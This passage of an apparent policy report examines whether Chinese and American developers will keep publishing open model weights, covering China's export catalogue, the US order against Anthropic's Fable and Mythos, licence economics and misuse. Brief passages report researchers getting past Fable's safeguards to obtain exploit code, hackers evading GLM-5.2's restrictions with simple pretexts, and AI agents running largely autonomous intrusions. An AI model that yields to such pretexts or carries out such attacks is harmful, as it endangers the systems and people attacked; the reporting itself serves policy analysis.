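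A securities analyst told Cailian Press that many foreign customers had been holding back because they were unsure whether Chinese models complied with the rules. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses said smaller companies had been cautious abroad because they had to guess where the limits were. Both expected registration to make things easier. Neither is neutral, but they make a reasonable point that a known procedure can be less of an obstacle than an unwritten rule.

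Two registrations are weak evidence of how the system will treat a more dangerous model. Both came in the first week, when Beijing had good reason to show that the process worked. The reports do not mention Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 5 November, while the registration duty was in force, but its registration has not been publicly confirmed.

### Which models the reported tests would catch

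MOFCOM's spokesperson said that most entries in the draft have specific technical thresholds. Press reports give two for restricted model weights, 10^26 training operations and 2 trillion parameters, and mention a third test whose content is unconfirmed. It is unclear whether a model has to meet one of the tests or all of them. The numbers are not in the main text of Announcement No. 48, which leaves technical details to an annex, so the following example is provisional.

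The parameter test requires only a model's total size, but the compute test requires an estimate, because developers rarely publish the number of operations they used in training. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, since each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active parameters, so training takes about 6.2 × 10^11 operations per token. Moonshot would have to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

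The table applies the same calculation to the other models. For DeepSeek, it uses the larger of the two active sizes, 16 billion. A dash marks an unconfirmed figure.

| Model | Total parameters | Over 2 trillion? | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | yes | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | yes | about 160 trillion |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | yes | about 235 trillion |
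| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | no | about 1,040 trillion |
| MiniMax M3.1-Flash-Preview | – | – | – |

People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reports that the pre-training behind Sea-Lion v4, AI Singapore's Qwen-based model from late 2025, used 36 trillion tokens. Training Kimi K3.1 Pro on that much text would have taken about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. Newer models may have used far more text, and the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, but Moonshot's total training computation would have to be more than four times the estimate to reach the threshold.

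So the result depends heavily on how the tests combine. If exceeding either threshold is enough, both Kimi models and Qwen4-Max contain restricted technology, but if a model has to exceed both, probably none of the models in the table does. DeepSeek's model is well below both thresholds. Qwen4-Max raises no export question while Alibaba sells it only through an API, but Alibaba would need a licence to publish the weights if size alone were enough.

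DeepSeek registered anyway. Its larger V4-Pro was also under the reported limit. The company may have been preparing for V4.1-Pro, or its models may use some other technology on the list. Or it may have registered to be safe, which would be natural when companies have to judge for themselves.

Neither number measures what a model can do. DeepSeek ranks V4.1-Flash above V4-Pro, although V4.1-Flash has about a third as many parameters. Under a size limit, a developer could keep a model just below 2 trillion parameters and improve it by training it longer.

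The compute test has a similar weakness. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A test set at that level would have missed some of the most capable models. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. As algorithms improve, a fixed compute limit lets through stronger models, so Beijing would have to keep lowering it or add a test of dangerous abilities. The third test could turn out to measure such abilities, in which case it might catch DeepSeek's model after all.

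### Licensing gate or off switch

The comment period closed on 15 November. As of early December, it is unconfirmed whether the ministries have adopted the draft or changed it in response to comments. On 21 November People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, celebrated the release of the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the world's largest open-source model. The article does not mention the catalogue. It cites the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, so at least one other ministry presents open releases as a national success.

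The evidence so far suggests that Beijing is building a licensing system that will approve most releases. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who say that companies can still export restricted technologies if they comply with the rules. State media have an incentive to present the controls this way, so what companies have been able to release is stronger evidence. Moonshot published a model well above the reported size limit no more than three weeks after the announcement, and the Party's newspaper then praised it.

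The catalogue also gives Beijing a way to end releases without a new law. China's Foreign Trade Law already allows MOFCOM and other departments to draw up and adjust the catalogue. They could stop granting automatic licences for open-source releases, and then delay or refuse each application. They could also move the entry for large models from restricted to prohibited. The registration duty took effect on the day they announced it, which shows how quickly they can act.

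The ministries have changed the catalogue several times since 2001. In July 2025 they added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* describes this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them. China does not yet lead in AI. If its models overtook American ones, Beijing would have more to protect and less need to win users by giving the weights away, and the ministries could then make the catalogue much stricter.

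Beijing could also stop a release without the catalogue. MOFCOM called in the leading companies in July, before any draft existed, and few Chinese companies would publish a model after officials had told them not to. The catalogue adds a written rule that applies to every developer, including small ones that officials would not think to call, and gives the ministry records of who plans to release what. A formal rule might protect openness a little, because a company that has registered can show that it followed an approved procedure.

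New legislation could go further, though it is at an early stage. The best-known proposal, the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, is an expert draft from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences with no official status. Zhou Hui, who led the drafting group, favours tiered regulation, but Cheung and Wang found in August that the idea had not yet entered legislation. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering AI systems' whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could require safety tests before any release, including releases only for users in China, which an export rule does not cover.

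A complete ban looks unlikely soon, because Beijing has just built a procedure for approving releases and has allowed the release of the largest open model since the procedure took effect. Officials are more likely to require a security assessment for the strongest models, as Chen proposed. They could do this by ending automatic licences for those models alone. Developers would then publish later or remove some abilities first, as Z.ai and Moonshot have already done without being ordered to. A serious cyberattack or a Chinese lead over American models could make officials go further. They could then act within days, but only against models whose weights were not yet public.

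## What American export controls can and cannot stop

American export rules stop applying to most technology once its owner has published it, whereas China's draft catalogue would require a Chinese developer to get at least an automatic licence before publishing a listed model. The American government can still act before an American company publishes a model, and it can restrict what Americans do with Chinese models. It has much less power over whether a Chinese company publishes one.

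### Why published weights fall outside the rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American exports need a licence. Its Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending any of these abroad can count as an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count, as a "deemed export".

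The regulations currently exempt unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Posting it on a public website is enough, so weights on Hugging Face under an MIT licence qualify, whoever trained them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links the exemption to the free access to information that the First Amendment protects.

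If an American developer used a custom licence that forbade users to pass its weights on, or let only approved users download them, Commerce could argue that the model did not count as published. A developer that restricted its licence for safety reasons might then need an export licence too.

The exemption also has two exceptions, for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The second is closer to the case of AI because it covers files that anyone can download from the internet. Commerce could write a third exception for model weights with dangerous abilities, though it would probably have to defend the rule in court against a free-speech challenge.

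### The Diffusion Framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to control model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, initially those trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). BIS would normally approve exports to a group of close allies and refuse the rest.

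Published weights needed no licence, and neither did closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if their training had passed 10^26 operations. Controlling these weaker closed models would have achieved little, since a rival could download something better. The threshold for requiring a licence would therefore have risen with each stronger open release.

According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the Framework exempted models built on open weights unless the developer added more training than the larger of two amounts, 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of what the most advanced open model had taken. The quarter is the larger amount if that open model took more than 10^26 operations. If it took 4 × 10^26, a company could add up to 10^26 operations of its own, keep the resulting model closed and still export it without a licence.

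The Framework also claimed authority over the weights of any closed model above the threshold that a foreign developer trained on chips BIS controlled. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), concluded that few closed models above the threshold would escape this claim, but doubted that BIS could enforce it abroad or that foreign developers would comply.

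A Chinese company that took the rule seriously could have avoided it by publishing its weights. In its *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security even added that its guidelines for data centres did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". On paper, Washington's rule therefore slightly favoured open releases from China, unlike Beijing's draft, which slightly favours closed models.

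The licence requirement never applied in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the Framework, which it said had "stifled American innovation". BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement without giving a date. It did not immediately publish the notice formally removing the rule, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS was still not enforcing the control on weights in mid-2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

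### The order against Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without using the Framework. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

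At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

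Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt essentially all new frontier models. In the company's later tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit. One was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order did not affect.

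On 26 June Commerce allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls said Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. As Spencer Fane points out, the letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

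Commerce could act this quickly because an "is informed" letter needs no public rulemaking. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter also didn't need the review by other departments that licence applications go through.

The legal basis was weaker, because BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, but the bill was still pending in June.

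Commerce could reply that foreign users can distil a model from its answers. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously work out the source code from it. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not turn ordinary access into an export. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order. It is unconfirmed whether a court has ruled.

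### Whether Commerce could stop an American open release

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that weights are the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, which makes them a better legal target than access. An order against an open-weight model that its developer had not yet published could therefore have a firmer legal basis than the order against Fable.

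If the Commerce Department learned that an American developer was about to publish a model that could write working exploits, it could send the developer a letter requiring a licence for any export of the weights. The developer might argue that it needs no licence because the regulations don't apply to weights posted publicly. It is unclear which side would win, but few companies would risk criminal penalties to test the argument.

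The letter could stop an open release only if it arrived before the developer uploaded the weights. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable three days after launch because the weights had never left its servers, but no one can recall open weights once others have downloaded them.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June may give officials the warning they need. It sets up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but S&P Global reported that Kessler told the committee BIS could still restrict the spread of a model whose developer bypassed the framework. After a government request, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. An open-weight developer could do something similar by offering its model as a service first and publishing the weights later.

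Stopping an American release would barely change the open frontier today, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. It would matter much more if Chinese developers stopped releasing frontier weights and American developers had to replace them.

### Proposals against Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are also a commercial threat. America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative, according to Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*. As of early December 2026, the American measures and proposals against Chinese models stand as follows:

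- Procurement. The Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement in October. This is the firmest step so far, but it applies only to government purchases.
- Sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened them after the White House accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models. It is unconfirmed whether the Treasury has followed through. Moonshot was still able to put Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, an American platform, by 5 November.
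- A wider ban or restriction. Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models in July, but a general ban on downloading or using their weights is unconfirmed.
- Labelling. A rule could make companies disclose that a product runs on a Chinese model. This would be milder than a ban, and no federal requirement of this kind is confirmed.

Export law is a poor tool for a general ban on Chinese models, because they are coming into the country. Executive Order 13873, which deals with foreign adversaries' technology in American networks, is a more natural one. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is a bad fit for the Fable order because it targets imports, but that makes it better suited to Chinese models.

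Commerce has not been eager to use this power. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler why BIS had not acted on an October 2025 request from four committee chairmen to use it in several high-risk sectors. Kessler told another member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for both this order and most Treasury sanctions, could also limit a ban because it protects "informational materials" from control. The customer suing over Fable has invoked this protection, which seems to apply more strongly to a free, published file than to access to a paid service. A court might therefore let the Treasury forbid payments to Moonshot but not downloads of Kimi.

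Even a limited ban could have a large effect. Amazon, which sells access to GLM-5.3, would almost certainly obey it, and so would most large companies. A programmer could still download the weights from a site outside the United States, but businesses would be reluctant to build products on them.

### Why Washington's hold on Chinese developers is indirect

All of these powers work through people and companies that American law can reach. The table compares what Washington might use these powers to achieve.

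| Aim | Who would have to comply | Main tools | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an American open release | the American developer | "is informed" letter | must arrive before publication |
| Deter American use of Chinese weights | federal agencies, cloud companies and other businesses | procurement rules, sanctions, import restrictions | protection for informational materials |
| Make release less worthwhile for Chinese developers | American customers and hosts | the same restrictions on use | the developer can publish anyway |

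A Chinese company that trains a model in China and posts the weights does not need the US government's permission. The exemption for published technology also covers foreign developers. The Commerce Department could narrow the exemption and revive the Framework's claim of jurisdiction over models trained on American chips, but it would still have to enforce those rules on companies in China.

Washington can change how much a Chinese company gains from publishing its weights. A broad ban on Chinese models would remove much of the benefit for a company such as Z.ai, which opened its models partly to enter the American market. A narrower ban could increase the benefit. If Washington blocked payments for Chinese APIs but still allowed downloads, publishing weights would become the main way for Chinese companies to reach American users.

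Chinese developers would also keep their users in other countries, and may have gained more because of the Fable order. Customers around the world lost access to a model for 18 days because of a letter to its developer. Spencer Fane advised companies that depend on a single model to make sure their suppliers have a substitute ready. Downloaded weights are an obvious choice for customers who want a substitute that no government can switch off, though it is unknown how many have moved to them for this reason.

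American pressure alone is therefore unlikely to make the leading Chinese developers stop publishing weights. It could be the deciding factor for a company such as Alibaba, which already sells its best model only as a service and would have even less reason to publish if it lost American users. American chip controls affect Chinese developers more directly, but mainly by limiting how good their next models can be. A shortage of chips is, if anything, a reason to publish weights, as Webster argues.

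## Whether the leading developers will close for revenue

A developer may stop releasing weights because it needs the money, even without an order from Beijing or Washington. A company that publishes a model pays to train it and then competes with cloud companies that got it for free. Alibaba has kept the weights of its newest flagship model closed. Moonshot still publishes its weights but wants large companies to pay to use them. That may suit a start-up short of chips better than closing would.

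### Why an open model earns its developer so little

Suppose a developer charges $6 per million output tokens. That price has to cover both the chips that run the model and the cost of training it. A cloud company that downloads the weights pays only for the chips, so it might charge $4 and still make a profit. The developer then has to cut its price or lose customers, and either way it has less money for its next model. Moonshot and Z.ai have users all over the world but earn almost nothing when other companies host their models, according to *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026).

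The next model usually costs more. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3, its December 2024 model, cost about $5.6 million in rented chip time. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as in the earlier estimate, the run used nearly seven times as much computation, which would cost about $38 million at V3's cost per operation. Newer chips may have made the run cheaper, but the $38 million leaves out reinforcement learning, failed experiments and salaries.

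Not every customer of an outside host is a lost sale, though. *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new users after Kimi K3 came out because it lacked computing power. Moonshot could not have served many of the people who used K3 elsewhere, but it missed out on payment from the companies that did serve them.

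### Alibaba's return to a closed flagship

Alibaba has more to gain from closing than a start-up does. It can sell a model together with computing power, data storage and technical support, and build it into its own office and shopping software. When a customer runs Qwen on another company's cloud, Alibaba loses the sale of all these services as well as the model fee. 钛媒体's *千问迎战Kimi、DeepSeek，阿里的胜算在哪？* says that switching to Qwen is cheap for a business that already uses Alibaba Cloud. But it adds that businesses increasingly use several models in one system and give each task to whichever is better or cheaper, so they can easily replace Qwen.

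Alibaba already had a compromise when its internal dispute over openness reached the Chinese media in January 2026. Since its early models, it had released one line with open weights and sold a larger line, called Max, only as a service. In 2025 it offered Qwen2.5-Max only through an API and compared it with its open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, traces this history and confirms that Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max-scale model with open weights.

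This explains why reports disagree about whether Alibaba's earlier flagships were open. Stan contrasted Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships", whose weights were supposedly open. That is true if "flagships" means the best models in the open line, but only one Max model has had open weights, and Qwen3-Max was closed like Qwen4-Max.

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and promised to release the weights the following week, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. Four days later, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that Alibaba planned to take a share of what large commercial users earned from the model. Until then, customers had generally been able to run most of Alibaba's open models in their own data centres without paying it. Alibaba was still negotiating and had not settled on a percentage.

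The weights appeared on the night of 12 August, according to 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). Many Qwen3 models had come with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but this one had its own. Anyone may run, modify and even sell versions of the model, with two main conditions for large businesses, as 腾讯科技 explains:

- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name prominently.
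- A company that sells access to models or an AI work assistant needs a separate licence before commercial use if its whole group took in more than $50 million over twelve consecutive months.

The second condition counts the group's total revenue, so Amazon would need permission before selling any requests, while a small host with $20 million in revenue would not. Alibaba could still ask for a share of revenue when it grants the separate licence, but whether any large host has agreed to pay one is unconfirmed.

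Alibaba also withheld some features from the published model, which handles only text and always reasons before it answers. The hosted version adds image input, a mode that answers without reasoning first, a longer default context and built-in tools. In the terms used earlier, the August release combined licensed closure with reduced closure.

In November Alibaba went further and withheld the Qwen4-Max weights altogether. Its launch post does not mention releasing them, so the reason has to be inferred. The most likely reason is revenue. Alibaba had redesigned the model to use less computation, and the average cost of a task on its internal test of office work fell from $4.43 to $1.67. If Alibaba had released the weights, other hosts could have offered much of the same saving. Safety is a less convincing explanation, because Alibaba had already removed training data aimed at attack skills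 and did not present the model as too dangerous to release.

Alibaba charges foreign customers less than it did before the closure. Qwen3.8-Max cost them $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 and $4.50. For now, the company seems to want more customers on its own cloud rather than a higher price from each.

Alibaba has kept its promise to go on publishing smaller models, and is back to the two lines it had before August. Куликова's *Alibaba впервые выложила в открытый доступ ИИ-модель семейства Qwen4* reports that by 7 December the company had released Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first open model of the new family. With 35 billion parameters, it is about one-seventieth the size of Qwen4-Max. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* says that other small and medium models will follow.

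### Meta closed first and then partly reopened

Meta's Llama licences allowed free commercial use, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission. Meta then moved away from open flagship models, keeping the weights of its first Muse Spark models closed. It later partly returned to open flagships.

Meta began to return to open releases in August 2026, when it published Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under what it called a "permissive" licence. It also announced developer access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg argued in an essay that a few companies or governments should not control advanced AI. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he also asked for lower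 American barriers to open models, to help American models compete with Chinese ones, and that Meta planned to release more open models.

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the 816-billion-parameter model can run on high-end Apple desktop computers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes software released with the model that outsiders can use to train it further. The weights come with Meta's own licence, which Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* lists as "muse-model-license".

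By then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's newest model. Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September and would not say whether it would open the new model's weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether Meta has decided since.

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so its move to closed weights is weaker evidence than Alibaba's about whether developers will close for revenue. It had also struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a company that is behind gives up less by publishing its weights. But Meta shows that such a move can be temporary, and that a company can meet some of the demand for open weights with a model it has already replaced.

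### Charging for published weights

In July 2026, Goldman Sachs proposed a middle course it called "paid weights", in which developers would keep publishing their models but charge cloud platforms a fee to host them. Dina called this the open-source movement's first real answer to how it makes money.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence already had much the same structure as Alibaba's, with different thresholds. It allows broad use and modification, but very large commercial products must credit the model, and large companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement. By late August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from services based on K3, according to China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The talks were at an early stage, and their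 outcome is unconfirmed. Amazon's reported arrangement to share revenue from GLM-5.3 with Z.ai suggests that a large American cloud company will accept such terms.

At a 30% revenue share, hosts would have to sell about $127 million of access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for Moonshot to recover the estimated $38 million cost of the training run. That is a lot of sales, but they would not require Moonshot to buy chips.

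A fee of this size can also make closing less attractive. Suppose outside hosts sell $100 million of access to a model each year and pay its developer $30 million. If the developer closes the model, it loses the fee and earns only from customers who move to its own service. If running costs take half of that revenue, customers who spend more than $60 million a year have to move for the developer to come out ahead. A company with spare chips and a large sales force might manage that, and it might charge more for a closed model. Moonshot probably couldn't, since it had to turn new users away.

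The table compares the terms on which these companies offer their large models. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Model | Licence | Which hosts need permission | Kept for the developer's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | MIT | none | some serving software |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own | those with over $10 billion in annual revenue, after a security review | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | large hosts | – |
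| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | those whose group revenue exceeds $50 million over twelve months | image input, extra mode, built-in tools |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | – | – |
| Qwen4-Max | service only | no outside hosting | the whole model |

MiniMax also keeps some features for its own service. According to 腾讯科技, its open release of the video model H3 left out tools that improve the finished video, including one that regenerates it at higher resolution. MiniMax's export registration covers overseas licences as well as open releases, so the company may charge some foreign users. The fees and thresholds in its licences are unconfirmed.

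Charging for weights works best with companies that are easy to find. Amazon can't hide that it hosts Kimi on a public service, but a business that runs the model on its own machines is much harder to check. Small hosts below the threshold can also offer the model without paying and push prices down. American sanctions could stop the largest hosts from paying Moonshot. Even so, a developer needs agreements with only a few big clouds to earn income from a good part of its model's use.

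### DeepSeek has kept a permissive licence

DeepSeek charges hosts nothing, so in theory it has the most to gain from changing its terms. But it released V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence after raising 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in May. Investors were therefore willing to put that much into a company that lets anyone sell its models.

With this money, DeepSeek has no immediate need to close its models for revenue. The money would pay for more than a hundred training runs at $38 million each, the estimated cost of training Kimi K3.1 Pro, although DeepSeek also has to buy chips and pay researchers.

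DeepSeek's prices may show whether open releases can support it in the long run. TechNode reported in a 6 August headline that the company planned significant API price increases, but how far it carried them out is unconfirmed. If DeepSeek can raise prices and keep its business customers while other hosts sell the same model for less, those customers are paying for something besides the weights, such as reliability or direct support. If they leave, DeepSeek will have a stronger reason to charge hosts or stop releasing its weights.

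A developer that closed its frontier models would also lose some of the reach and trust that open weights bring. Alibaba can limit this loss by publishing small Qwen models for the programmers who build on them. DeepSeek is known mainly for its strongest models and has no cloud business to bring in customers, so it would risk losing more.

### How to tell whether revenue is deciding

Alibaba now keeps its flagship model closed and releases smaller models openly. This could reflect a search for revenue or a concern about safety, since the largest models are usually the most dangerous. What Alibaba does with an old flagship should help distinguish the two motives. A model loses most of its commercial value once its replacement is on sale, but its dangerous abilities remain. If Alibaba releases the weights of Qwen4-Max soon after launching the model's successor, revenue was probably the reason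 for withholding them.

A delay in releasing weights suggests a revenue motive if it lasts until the next product launch, and caution if it ends with a safety report and a changed model. Alibaba took nine days to publish Qwen3.8-Max. Meta took about two months after it announced developer access to Muse Spark 1.2, and by then it had a newer model to sell. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after fourteen days, citing safety as the reason for the delay.

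Licence terms are the easiest sign to check because they are public. Z.ai asks very large hosts for a security review. Alibaba and Moonshot ask for separate commercial agreements above a threshold, which Alibaba sets low enough to include many ordinary cloud companies. Lower thresholds, a fixed royalty or a ban on competing hosts would each suggest that developers were trying to earn more from open models. A developer that still earned too little might close its models.

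On this evidence, Alibaba will probably keep its best models closed for commercial reasons, while the start-ups try licence fees first. V4.1-Pro will be a useful test of DeepSeek's motives. The company could be acting for safety if it withholds the weights under its December policy, but will almost certainly be acting for money if it publishes them and replaces the MIT licence with one that charges hosts.

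## Whether a serious misuse incident would end open releases

A developer that can afford to keep publishing its weights might still stop if someone used one of its models to do serious harm. The pressure to stop would be greatest if the harm made headlines worldwide, investigators traced it to a named open-weight model, and the attacker plausibly could not have done it without that model. People misused open-weight models many times in 2025 and 2026, but no publicly known case clearly meets all three conditions.

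### Why investigators struggle to name the model

When someone misuses a closed model, the requests pass through the developer's servers. In *The Rise of Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Apostol describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group called GTG-1002 used an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to carry out most of an attack autonomously. Anthropic could investigate because it had the group's requests. If the group had run downloaded weights on its own computers, no developer would have had any requests to examine.

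Investigators would then need the attacker's machine. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examines what they might recover from it, including the program that ran the model, the model itself and the user's prompts. They would first have to find a suspect. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace a harmful agent to the account that controls it, but the method works only for hosted models because it relies on the provider's logs.

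Developers can also hide a watermark in the weights, and researchers are working on ways to tell whether one model derives from another, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Both techniques help investigators identify a model they have a copy of, but they help much less when the only evidence is a list of commands on a victim's server.

Investigators may be unable to tell which model was used in an attack, as happened after hackers targeted Taiwan's government in July 2026. Over four days, the hackers used up to eight AI agents to map 21 government systems, compromise at least 85 accounts and take more than 2,500 personnel records. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, reports that the Israeli security firm Dream called it the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government but could not determine which model the hackers had used.

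Attackers sometimes expose which model they used by mistake. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was able to study a hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai because the hacker's own AI agent put its home directory on the open internet. The logs showed that the agent ran on DeepSeek. However, the hacker used DeepSeek's API rather than downloaded weights, so DeepSeek could have received the same requests even if it had never released any weights. If the attack had caused a disaster, newspapers would probably still have blamed an open model. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal misuse of their products, which keeps even misuse through their own APIs out of the public record.

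### What people have done with open-weight models

Most documented cases involve hacking. In August 2026 the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using DeepSeek and other open models for routine tasks and for writing malware. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). Hackers had been discussing GLM-5.2 on forums since at least June. Some got past its restrictions with very simple pretexts, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

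Two reports from late 2026 describe larger thefts. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) covers a campaign against Node.js servers whose victims included SoftBank and Harvard. *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (IntelFusions, 2026) describes a criminal who used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so using one doesn't show that the criminal used open weights.

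The table compares these cases with the conditions for a trigger. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Case | Harm | Open-weight model named | Possible without that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | 85 accounts compromised, over 2,500 records taken | no | – |
| State-affiliated Chinese groups, reported August 2026 | number of attacks more than doubled | DeepSeek, but not for every attack | yes, on a smaller scale |
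| Hacker in Zhuhai, active May 2026 | data taken from three organisations | DeepSeek | yes, the successful attacks were manual |
| Rhysida affiliate, reported November 2026 | data taken from organisations in several countries | – | probably, through leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw |
| Node.js campaign, reported December 2026 | over 50,000 passwords, keys and other secrets taken | – | – |

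Fraud and abuse imagery have received less attention in the debate about frontier models, partly because neither requires a frontier model. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks described two criminal chatbots on sale for tasks such as writing phishing emails. One ran on Mixtral, an older open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other on xAI's hosted Grok. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery, found that offenders were making such images with open models on their own computers. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to make these images. The offence covers specialised tools, so developers can still publish general image models.

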